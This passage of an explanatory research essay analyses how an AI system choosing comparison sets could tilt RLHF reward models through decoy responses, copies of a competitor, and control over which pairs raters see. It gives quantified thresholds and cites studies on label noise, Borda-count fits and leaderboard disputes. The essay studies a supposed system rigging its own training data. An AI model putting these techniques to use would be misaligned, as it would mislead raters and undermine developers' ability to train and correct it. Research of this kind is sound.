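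The method could work for a set chooser, which would fit a model to raters' past choices and search for additions that favour the target. But the adversary in the game controlled what people learned about the same two squares over many rounds, not which options they compared, and every reward could influence later choices. Raters of AI responses usually receive no reward that depends on which response they pick, and they then move on to a new prompt. A set chooser may have only one opportunity to influence each comparison, so the 20-point shift in the game is a poor guide to what it could achieve.

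## What does a tilted comparison do to the reward model?

A set chooser can change how a language model writes only if the votes it wins for its target also shift the fitted reward model toward that target. The reward model scores each response on its own, so it treats votes gained from a decoy as evidence that the target is better.

### From choices to scores

In the kettle example, raters who see only the pair choose the target 45% of the time and the competitor 55%. The logit model fits these choices by placing the target slightly below the competitor:

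$$r(\text{target}) - r(\text{competitor}) = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx -0.20$$

With the decoy's invented pull of 0.45, the shares were 54% for the target, 42% for the competitor and 4% for the decoy. A reward model fitted only to these sets would place the target above the competitor:

$$r(\text{target}) - r(\text{competitor}) = \ln\frac{0.54}{0.42} \approx +0.25$$

A real dataset would probably mix the two. Suppose that a share $q$ of the comparisons includes the decoy and the rest are plain pairs. The two responses then win these shares of all comparisons:

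$$\text{target} = 0.45(1-q) + 0.54q = 0.45 + 0.09q$$

$$\text{competitor} = 0.55(1-q) + 0.42q = 0.55 - 0.13q$$

The best-fitting scores are the ones that predict as many wins for each response as it actually had. In every set, the logit model predicts wins for the target and competitor in the ratio of their exponentiated scores, so their total wins must have that ratio too:

$$r(\text{target}) - r(\text{competitor}) = \ln\frac{0.45 + 0.09q}{0.55 - 0.13q}$$

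The target overtakes the competitor when $0.45 + 0.09q$ exceeds $0.55 - 0.13q$, which happens once the decoy appears in more than about 45% of the comparisons. If the developer first splits each choice into pairs of winner and loser, the threshold falls to about 44%, because the target also beats the decoy slightly more often than the competitor does. The whole shift in this calculation comes from the raters, although badly chosen comparisons can distort scores even when raters are unbiased.

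A weaker decoy has to appear in more of the comparisons to reverse the order. With a pull of 0.34, the estimate from the gambling experiment with 16 people, it has to appear in about 60% of them. With a pull of 0.1, roughly what the data on houses from Dumbalska and colleagues imply, the order never reverses, because adding the decoy to every comparison would only halve the target's deficit, from 0.20 to 0.10.

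Even a smaller deficit would affect the language model, because training amplifies differences in score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the result of ideal training:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. The number $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. If the original model writes the target and the competitor equally often, and nothing else, the trained model writes the target this often:

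| Comparisons with the decoy | Target's score minus competitor's | Target's share, β = 5 | Target's share, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | -0.20 | 27% | 12% |
| 25% | -0.09 | 39% | 29% |
| 50% | +0.02 | 53% | 55% |
| 75% | +0.13 | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | +0.25 | 78% | 93% |

At the higher setting, adding decoys to a quarter of the comparisons raises the target's share from 12% to 29%, though the reward model still scores the competitor higher.

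### Why the target is usually a trait

These calculations assume that raters compare the same responses many times. In practice, a particular answer may appear only once, so a few extra votes for it would achieve little. A set chooser gains more by favouring a trait, such as brevity. If it adds decoys that help the shorter answer across thousands of prompts, the reward model can learn to score short answers higher, even on prompts where no rater saw a decoy.

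Shapira and colleagues worked out when biased choices teach a reward model to favour a trait, in their case sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, they pair each response that has the trait with each one that lacks it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the response with the trait. If the logit model fits raters' choices, the reward model scores responses with the trait higher on average exactly when this average log-odds is positive.

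Because the test averages log-odds rather than wins, a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose brief answers win 45% of choices in half of the pairings and 20% in the other half. Their average log-odds are -0.79. A decoy with a pull of 0.45 in every set raises the average to -0.34. Brief answers would then win most choices in the closer half, but the reward model would still score them lower on average.

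Context effects break the logit model's assumptions, so Shapira and colleagues' second result is more relevant here. It guarantees a preference for the trait only if the average log-odds exceed an allowance for the logit model's poor fit. If all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the model is off by two percentage points on average, the allowance is 0.125, so the guarantee may not cover a small tilt.

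The decoy's own defeats are a more awkward problem for the set chooser, because the decoy is a short answer too. Splitting 100 choices from the kettle set into winners and losers gives these results between short and thorough answers:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Target beats competitor | 54 |
| Competitor beats target | 42 |
| Decoy beats competitor | 4 |
| Competitor beats decoy | 42 |

Short answers win 58 times and lose 84 times. A reward model that could detect only length would score short answers at ln(58/84), or about -0.37, relative to thorough ones. That is lower than the -0.20 it would learn from plain pairs, so the decoy would have backfired. The set chooser needs a decoy whose flaw the reward model can detect as well as the raters can, so that training attributes the defeats to the flaw and not to brevity. A large reward model may well detect a missing rinsing step, but nobody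 seems to have tested this.

Reward models can carry a preference from one kind of prompt to another. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two strong reward models, which had already learned from 26 million preference pairs, on just 1,000 pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance. In every pair, they labelled the harmful advice as the preferred response. They then tested the models on new questions in eight fields, including law, sport and home repairs.

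Before this training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful advice higher. It did so for 86% of pairs from the other seven fields after training on medicine, and for 97% after training on finance. The preference carried over less to open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, where the overall figures were 17% and 37%. A control model trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers favoured harmful advice in under 10% of pairs, so the content of the labels mattered, not just the extra training.

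These labels were far more extreme than anything a decoy could produce. All 1,000 pairs were labelled in the same direction, whereas the kettle decoy raises one response's share of the votes between two responses from 45% to 56%. Harmful advice may also be an unusually easy trait to generalise. Puri and Prakash found smaller shifts when they used direct preference optimization to train language models on the same pairs. Preference for the harmful response rose from 25% to about 70% in Llama and from 23% to about 30% in Qwen, another open model.

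Length is a better comparison for a weak tilt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model following a rule of preferring longer responses matched 57% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, about the same advantage as the target's 56% in the decoy sets. It also cites earlier work showing that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges together preferred the more verbose of two matched responses 60% of the time and the more structured one (for instance, one with lists) 89.5% of the time. It links these preferences to imbalances in the training data. A set chooser that favoured long answers would therefore reinforce an existing bias, while one that favoured short answers would have to overcome it.

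### Swapped choices and flipped labels

*Aligning to Illusions*, published by Wenbin Wu in March 2026, tested whether raters notice when a recorded choice is not their own and how wrong labels affect a reward model. In the first experiment, 50 online workers each judged 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they saw the response they had picked and explained why it was better. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected.

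The workers failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of their swaps. In 21% of the swapped trials, they gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. One worker chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. In another 35% of trials, the reasons fitted the original choice, even though the worker had raised no objection. In a similar share, the reasons were too vague to tell which response they fitted.

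The experiment suggests that raters would be unlikely to correct a choice that a decoy had shifted, and that their written explanations would not reliably reveal the shift. It did not test whether the other responses in a set can change a preference, and its explanation page showed only one response, while many annotation platforms keep both responses visible.

In a separate experiment on wrong labels, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, flipped the labels on a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. Wu then tested the models on comparisons with their original labels, measuring accuracy (the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher) and reward margin (the average difference between the two scores).

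The margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion. Accuracy hardly changed at first:

| Labels flipped at random | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

At 50%, the labels contain no information about what raters preferred, but the model still tended to score longer responses higher, so length, a surface trait, had partly replaced the missing preference signal.

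Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. After the small-margin flips, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels, compared with 23% after the large-margin flips and 20% after random flips. Close pairs are also the ones in which a decoy can most easily change the winner. But the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, and a decoy would change only some of them.

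Finally, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on unaltered labels scored their picks. The model trained with half the labels flipped did no better than random selection. But its own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu did not train a language model on any of these rewards.

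### Errors that point the same way

Random flips are only a rough stand-in for decoys. If a response truly wins a share $p$ of comparisons and a share $f$ of the labels are flipped at random, its recorded share is

$$p' = (1-f)p + f(1-p)$$

Flipping 45% of the labels in the plain kettle comparison would reduce the competitor's share from 55% to 50.5%, leaving it still ahead. Random flips push every result towards a tie but cannot reverse one until more than half the labels are flipped.

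Decoys in 45% of the comparisons would wipe out the same lead with a net change in only about 5% of the labels, because the changes all favour the target. Wu's halving points of 16% and 33% are therefore a poor guide to how much tilting a reward model can withstand, since they measure how quickly the signal weakens, whereas a tilt replaces part of it with a different signal. The accuracy results are more informative. Accuracy falls by less than a point when 10% of labels are wrong, so it would probably not reveal a 5% change. If the test comparisons contained the same decoys as the training data, learning the tilt would even improve accuracy.

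Hiring more raters wouldn't correct the tilt. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but a decoy shown to everyone pushes all the raters in the same direction, so adding raters would only measure the tilted result more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters' working conditions. Because raters share those conditions, the resulting biases may be correlated, and checking whether raters agree will not remove them.

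### Repeated rounds

No published experiment appears to have followed a decoy through repeated rounds in which each newly trained model writes the next candidates, so the decoy's long-term effects can only be inferred.

If each round starts from the previous round's model, the formula for ideal training implies that small tilts compound. Ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ and the same scores have the same effect as one round with $\beta = 10$. With decoys in every comparison, the target's share would rise from 50% to 93%, when it should have fallen to 12%. Restarting from the original model each time would prevent this, but the scores would still be tilted.

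Comparisons without decoys in later rounds could undo the damage. If the developer pools four equal rounds and only the first contains decoys, the decoys appear in 25% of the data and the competitor stays ahead. If the first two rounds contain decoys, the target still has a slight lead after all four. But as the model changes, it produces less of the evidence needed to correct it. Shapira and colleagues point out that only comparisons between a response with the trait and one without it can shift the relative scores of the two groups. Once the model writes the target 93% of the time, only about 14% of independently sampled pairs contain both kinds of answer, down from 50% at the start.

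Some of this fits what researchers have measured without decoys. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training on a small language model, with a much larger reward model standing in for human raters. New comparisons brought the trained reward models closer to the simulated raters' preferences, though the gains levelled off after three rounds. Pooling the data from every round and restarting from the original language model worked best. Training that continued from the latest model instead often failed to recover from earlier mistakes.

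The labels in that study were not tilted, so the reward models moved towards the right answer. If every round included decoys, the same process should move them towards the tilted preferences instead.

Other researchers have studied loops in which a model trains directly on the outputs people pick. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proved that this maximises the expected reward behind those picks. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues let users' tastes drift towards what the model produced. They proved that an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually crowds out the others.

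In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues simulated users who favoured aeroplanes. The share of aeroplanes among the image generator's outputs rose from about 10% to over 95% after 20 rounds. When 90% of each training batch came from a balanced set of real images, the mix stayed close to even. The simulated preference was much stronger than the kettle decoy's effect, so a weak tilt would take longer to dominate. Wei and colleagues assumed that users follow the logit model, under which a decoy cannot give the target an advantage over the competitor, so their results show only how an advantage might grow once it exists.

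Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, proved that when some of the picks come from malicious users, the model still improves by honest users' standards as long as the scores behind the malicious picks are positively correlated with those behind the honest ones. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and adding real data is not enough to restore the guarantee.

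Raters influenced by a decoy would still prefer accurate, readable answers, so their choices would agree with honest ones about most things. But the level of agreement depends on what the model currently writes. In early rounds, answers would vary widely in quality, and the model could improve despite the tilt. Once nearly all its answers were accurate and readable, they might differ mainly in length, and training on the tilted choices could then make the model worse.

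## Can the comparison set tilt the result when raters are unbiased?

The comparison set can tilt the result even when every rater has a fixed order of preference among the possible responses and reports it honestly, whatever else is on the screen. A standard reward model can still score the less popular of two responses higher because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which the combined choices of people with different tastes need not satisfy. A system that chooses the set could exploit this to favor one response by adding copies of its competitor when raters pick a single response, or by adding a suitable weak response when they rank several.

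### Copies of the competitor

A reworded copy of the target splits the target's votes, so a set chooser would do better to copy the competitor. Xu and colleagues work through a case in which 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. Raters see two interchangeable responses of the popular kind and one rival. The majority divides evenly between the two copies, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The logit model can match these shares only by scoring the rival above both copies:

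$$r(\text{rival}) - r(\text{copy}) = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.29$$

With only one copy in the set, the shares would have been 60% and 40%, and the rival would have scored 0.41 points below the copy. Each rater's preferences are the same in both cases.

In the kettle example, 45% of raters prefer the target and 55% the competitor. If the set contains $k$ interchangeable copies of the competitor and a share $p$ of raters prefer the target, the fitted gap is

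$$r(\text{target}) - r(\text{competitor}) = \ln\frac{k\,p}{1-p}$$

The gap is -0.20 with one copy, +0.49 with two and +0.90 with three. The invented decoy in the previous section produced a gap of only +0.25, and only by influencing the raters. If the rest of the comparisons are plain pairs, the target overtakes the competitor once more than 30% of comparisons include an extra copy, compared with about 45% for the decoy.

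Copying the competitor also suits a set chooser that wants to promote a trait such as brevity. A decoy for a short answer is also short, so its defeats count against brevity. Copies of a thorough competitor split the votes of raters who prefer thoroughness, so even a reward model that could detect only length would learn to favour short answers.

The method works only if the copies are close enough in quality for raters to split their votes between them. If raters agreed on which copy was better, they would all vote for it, and it would keep the competitor's full 55%.

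### When the model's own samples are lopsided

Copies can appear without anyone adding them deliberately. If a language model writes one kind of response most of the time, independent samples will often contain several of that kind. Xu and colleagues analysed this case for two kinds of response. They assumed that each rater prefers one kind and doesn't care which response of that kind they get, and that the reward model gives all responses of the same kind the same score.

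Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the model writes the majority's kind, and let $n$ be the number of responses in each set. Sets with only one kind reveal nothing about which kind raters prefer. In the remaining sets, the majority's kind fills this share of the places on average:

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

If the two kinds had equal scores, the logit model would predict that the majority's kind wins this share of choices. When a smaller share of raters prefers the majority's kind, the model can fit their choices only by giving that kind the lower score. In Proposition 4, Xu and colleagues state that, for sets of three or more responses, a language model trained on enough of this data will write only the minority's kind.

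For a model that writes the majority's kind 80% of the time, the threshold in sets of four is

$$F(0.8) = \frac{0.8 - 0.4096}{1 - 0.4096 - 0.0016} \approx 0.66$$

| Responses in each set | Support the majority's kind needs to score higher |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

A kind of response that 60% of raters prefer therefore scores higher in pairs but lower in sets of four. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, which used these percentages, the language model consistently wrote what the majority preferred after training on pairs, and what the minority preferred after training on larger sets. Direct preference optimization failed in the same way.

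The prediction that the majority's kind completely disappears depends on Xu and colleagues' training formula, in which the penalty for moving away from the original model matters less and less as the dataset grows. A developer who kept the penalty strong would see a smaller shift in the same direction.

Repeated rounds might also limit the damage, because the distortion works against whichever kind fills too many places in the set. Once the model writes mostly the minority's kind, the next round's sets contain several copies of it, and the majority's kind regains the advantage. With sets of four and 60% support, the formula balances when the model writes the majority's kind about 68% of the time. Training might settle near that point or swing back and forth around it. A set chooser could prevent this correction by still putting several copies of the competitor in each set after the model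 writes mostly targets.

Some training methods have a related problem even when raters compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning uses the language model's probability of writing a response as its score. Xu and colleagues suppose that 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 equivalent phrasings and 40% prefer one with 100. Each phrasing of the popular idea should be 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other, but the less popular idea has ten times as many phrasings, so the trained model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Since a long answer can be phrased in more ways than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour length.

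### An experiment with one prompt

Xu and colleagues also tested copies with real responses and a trained reward model. Their only prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a brief answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The researchers sampled 200 answers from each model, 100 for training and validation and 100 for testing.

GPT-4 also simulated the raters. The researchers asked it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more in 70% of cases, and as someone who wanted a concise answer in the other 30%. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. In the first, each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. In the second, each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets, so they treated the three GPT-4 answers much like copies of one answer.

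The researchers then trained reward models based on a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated raters about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The model trained on sets of four agreed less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

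The formula for copies predicts this reversal. With 30% support and three copies of the competitor, the brief answer should score about 0.25 points higher. With two copies it should still score lower, so the researchers used just enough copies to change the winner.

This is good evidence that the problem affects neural reward models as well as idealized ones, but weaker evidence about ordinary training data. The researchers say that other prompts gave similar results, but they report results for only one, and no people took part. A factual question with a one-sentence answer also produces unusually similar responses. Longer answers from the same model might differ enough for raters to clearly prefer one, which would reduce vote-splitting.

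### Ranking removes one problem and creates another

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise choices might be more robust, though they warn that this could have other flaws. Whether it helps depends on what raters report. If they only pick a winner, the target in the kettle example beats each of the two competitor copies 45 times for every 27.5 losses, and the fitted gap is still +0.49.

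If raters rank all three responses, rank-breaking, which splits each ranking into pairs, solves the problem. The 55% who prefer the competitor place both copies above the target, in either order, and the other 45% place the target first. Each copy therefore beats the target in 55% of their pairwise comparisons, which matches the raters' preferences. Companies that collect full rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, are less exposed to distortion from copies than companies whose raters pick one response from four.

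But with rank-breaking, a weak response can change which response wins. Suppose raters rank the target, the competitor and the decoy as follows (the figures are invented).

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| Target, decoy, competitor | 40% |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 5% |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 50% |
| Competitor, decoy, target | 5% |

Most of the target's supporters want a short answer, so they prefer even the decoy, a flawed short answer, to the competitor, which is long. Most of the competitor's supporters put the decoy last. The competitor beats the target by 55% to 45%, as before. The target beats the decoy by 95% to 5%, while the competitor beats the decoy by only 60% to 40%.

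Rank-breaking produces each of the three pairs equally often. Adding up its win rates, the target has 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 wins, the competitor has 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, and the decoy has 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The Bradley-Terry fit must reproduce these totals, but it has only one score per response, so it cannot also match all three win rates:

| Pair | Raters' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
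| Target beats competitor | 45% | 59% |
| Target beats decoy | 95% | 81% |
| Competitor beats decoy | 60% | 74% |

The reward model therefore scores the target about 0.37 points above a response that most raters prefer to it. Under the formula for ideal training in the previous section, a model that started out writing the two equally often would write the target 87% of the time instead of 27% at the lower setting ($\beta = 5$).

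If raters had picked a single winner, this decoy would have had no effect, because nobody ranks it first. The target would still have received 45% of the choices and the competitor 55%. A set chooser would therefore need to know how raters give their answers before deciding what to add.

The decoy works because it loses to the target much more often than it loses to the competitor. When every pair is equally common, the target gets the higher score if

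$$P(\text{target beats decoy}) - P(\text{competitor beats decoy}) > P(\text{competitor beats target}) - P(\text{target beats competitor})$$

Here the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.10. This is nearly the pattern that Rath and colleagues recommend for psychological decoys, so a well-chosen decoy could help the target both by influencing raters and by distorting the fit.

The decoy's brevity is again a drawback, because adding the decoy lowers the short answers' win rate against long ones from 45% to 42.5%. The target therefore benefits only if the reward model can recognise the decoy's flaw.

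### How unpopular a target could win

A perfect decoy would rank second among all the target's supporters and last among everyone else. With $m$ such decoys in a ranking task, the target collects $m + p$ wins on average and the competitor collects $(m+1)(1-p)$, so the target scores higher when $p$ is greater than $1/(m+2)$. Filling a picking task with copies of the competitor leads to the same limit. In a set of $n$ responses, either method can put the target ahead if more than $1/n$ of raters prefer it:

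| Responses in the set | Support the target needs in a plain pair |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 33% |
| 4 | More than 25% |
| 9 | More than 11% |

With three or more responses, these limits are lower than the 39% support that the target needed with the earlier psychological decoy.

Real raters would not divide so neatly, especially over seven decoys, and an ordinary reward model would be little help in finding them. Copies of the competitor are easier to produce because a language model can reword an answer.

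### The Borda count

Voting theorists have a name for the rule that a reward model follows here. The Borda count gives each option points for every option ranked below it and chooses the one with the most points. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit puts responses in the same order as their Borda counts, which they define as a response's average chance of beating the others:

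$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

where $A$ is the pool of responses. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) adds that RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model always chooses the response with the highest Borda count. In the ranking example, that would be the target, though the competitor beats both of the other responses in head-to-head votes.

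A response's Borda count is an average over its opponents, so changing the opponents can change how responses rank. In an election, the candidates are usually fixed before anyone votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that language models are different, because the space of possible outputs is vast and the model changes while developers collect data. Whoever samples the responses therefore decides which opponents the average includes.

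Adding near-copies to the pool shifts the average too. If the ranking example included a second copy of the decoy, the predicted chance that the target beats the competitor would rise from 59% to about 68%. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that adding near-copies of existing responses can substantially change the standard fit.

Whether the choice of comparisons can tilt the result depends on how raters disagree. If the logit model described their choices correctly, the fit would recover the right scores from any sufficiently connected collection of comparisons. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit orders responses by their average value if raters' deviations from that average follow the same random pattern for every response. The kettle example breaks this condition because the target and the decoy both appeal to people who like short answers, so raters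 who like one tend to like the other.

Some real preference data appear to be far from this ideal. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. They trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, then measured how much of the variation in scores the response explained. In one version of their method, it explained 89% in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. The rest reflects hidden context, their term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Mixing two sets of instructions is an extreme case, so these figures don't show how often ordinary disagreements could reverse a result.

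### Showing only pairs is not enough

A third response can change the fit even if no rater sees it beside the other two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) shows this with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. The researchers then add green, which red's two supporters rank second and blue's three supporters rank last. Nobody's order of red and blue changes, but red now wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green.

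To test whether training would match this arithmetic, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons. For each one, a program randomly drew two colours and a simulated person to choose between them. The researchers used the results to train a reward model and a language model, both based on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The trained model almost always answered blue when the pool contained only red and blue, but almost always answered red when the pool also contained green.

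The researchers trained another copy of Gemma with a method that approximates a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in head-to-head majority votes. If one option wins every head-to-head vote, the lottery always picks it. This copy answered blue whether or not green was in the pool.

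The simulation used one-word answers and people with perfectly fixed preferences, so it shows that the reversal can persist through real training, not that it is common. The result still matters for a set chooser because every comparison was a pair. Comparing in pairs keeps raters from seeing a decoy beside both the target and the competitor, but the set chooser can still decide which responses are compared and how often.

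The win rates from the ranking example show how much this control could change the result. Suppose raters see only pairs, and the set chooser varies how many pairs compare the target with the competitor. Half of the remaining pairs compare the decoy with the target, and half compare the decoy with the competitor.

| Pairs that compare the target with the competitor | Predicted chance that the target beats the competitor |
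|---|---|
| 100% | 45% |
| 64% | 50% |
| 33% | 59% |
| None | 93% |

With no direct comparisons between the target and the competitor, the reward model has to infer which is better from how each did against the decoy. The target won 95% of its comparisons and the competitor won 60%, so the model predicts that the target would easily beat the competitor. A system that favors the target could therefore get this result by never having raters compare the two directly, even though most raters would prefer the competitor.

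A selection rule could create this gap by accident. One rule in ActiveUltraFeedback pairs a probably strong response with a probably weak one, which would make comparisons between two strong responses rare. Other rules choose pairs that are likely to be closely matched, and would tend to do the opposite.

### A dispute over a public leaderboard

Arena, the public site for comparing language models, has faced accusations that the selection of models distorts its rankings. It also fits a Bradley-Terry model, but scores each language model instead of each response. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

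The best-known complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerns which models enter the comparisons and which scores become public. Some companies tested several private versions of a model and published only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. The conference version of the paper does not name the company but adds that the model it released took second place. Since every score includes some luck, the highest of many scores will usually be an overestimate, even if voters are impartial.

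The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimate the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

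In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any company could test private versions if the site had capacity. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues objected that an assumption in LMArena's analysis was unrealistic because versions of a model often differ in ability.

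The operators are right that the identical copies do not show a reliable difference. Singh and colleagues' objection is also reasonable, but it weakens the charge of bias. If versions differ in ability, part of the gain from choosing the highest scorer is genuine, because it comes from choosing a better model.

Their complaint about which models are compared with each other is closer to the kettle example. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3%. The site had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and promised to mark retired models clearly.

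Singh and colleagues tested whether removing models could change the rankings of the rest by simulating contests among four models on two types of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 contests mostly used the first type, and the next 1,000 mostly used the second. Removing one model halfway through led to a completely different final order of the four than keeping them all, even though the simulated voters' preferences were the same in both cases.

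In another simulation, seven models had known abilities, and the Bradley-Terry formula set their chances of winning. The fit recovered the correct order when every model could meet every other, but misplaced four of the seven when the researchers allowed only a few match-ups. The error arose because too few pairs of models were compared, not because IIA failed. Neither simulation shows that a real model held the wrong place on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues did not have the site's complete voting records to check.

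Preference data pooled over many rounds of training could have the same weakness as the simulation with two types of task. Raters compare responses from an early version of a model only with other early responses, on the prompts in use at the time. If later rounds use different prompts, the reward model must combine comparisons made under different conditions, and a system that chooses which old responses to bring back for new comparisons could affect the result.

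## Would training lead a system to rig its comparisons?

Even if a system can tilt a comparison, training may not encourage it to. Training makes a behaviour more common when the behaviour earns reward and the training algorithm credits that reward to it. Raters reject the decoy itself, and any benefit goes to another response. Training would therefore encourage decoys only if it credited them with some of that benefit, which depends on how the developer assigns rewards.

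### When each response earns its own reward

In the usual arrangement, the language model writes each response independently and the reward model scores each one alone. A common training algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses with a reward model trained on human preferences. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses. GRPO then calculates each response's advantage, meaning how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average. The version in *DAPO* (2025) also divides by the standard deviation:

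$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

Suppose a group contains two brief answers to the kettle question, each with a score of 0, and two thorough ones, each with a score of 0.2. Now replace one of the brief answers with the decoy, which has a score of -2.2:

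| Response | Advantage without the decoy | Advantage with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | -1.00 | +0.44 |
| Thorough answer | +1.00 | +0.64 |
| Thorough answer | +1.00 | +0.64 |
| Second brief answer, or the decoy in its place | -1.00 | -1.73 |

The decoy lowers the group's average, so training now makes the remaining brief answer more likely instead of less. But the thorough answers still have a higher advantage than the brief one, and the decoy has by far the lowest. GRPO gives the decoy no credit for the brief answer's gain, so the model learns to write fewer decoys.

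Some developers instead have a judge compare the responses in a group, then turn the results into a reward for each response. *IRPM* (2026) describes this as a common way to use such judges. A decoy can then change how the other responses score relative to each other. In the earlier example with invented rankings, the target wins 70% of its comparisons with the other two responses, the competitor 57.5% and the decoy 22.5%. GRPO would reinforce the target most, although most raters prefer the competitor. But it would also make the decoy less likely, so the target would lose this advantage as decoys became rarer.

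The model also could not raise its average reward this way. Each win for one response is a loss for another, so the win rates in a group always average 50%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains that such comparisons only move reward between responses.

Training is more likely to favor decoys if all the responses in a set share one reward. A shared reward would give GRPO no training signal, because subtracting the group's average cancels it out. *Poly-EPO* (2026) avoids this by using set reinforcement learning, which compares each set's reward with a baseline for sets. Every response in a successful set then gets credit, including a decoy that helped another response win. But a model that writes responses independently can't limit its decoys to sets that contain the target. If it writes only targets and decoys, at most half of its two-response sets will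 contain one of each.

### When one output contains several drafts

A model that writes several drafts together can include a decoy whenever it would help. Researchers already train models to put several answers in one output. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the reward counts how many of the answers are correct. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), it depends on the best answer, so a weak answer does no harm except by taking up a place. A decoy wouldn't raise the reward in either case, because the scoring is automatic and each answer's score doesn't depend on the others, but people might be easier to sway.

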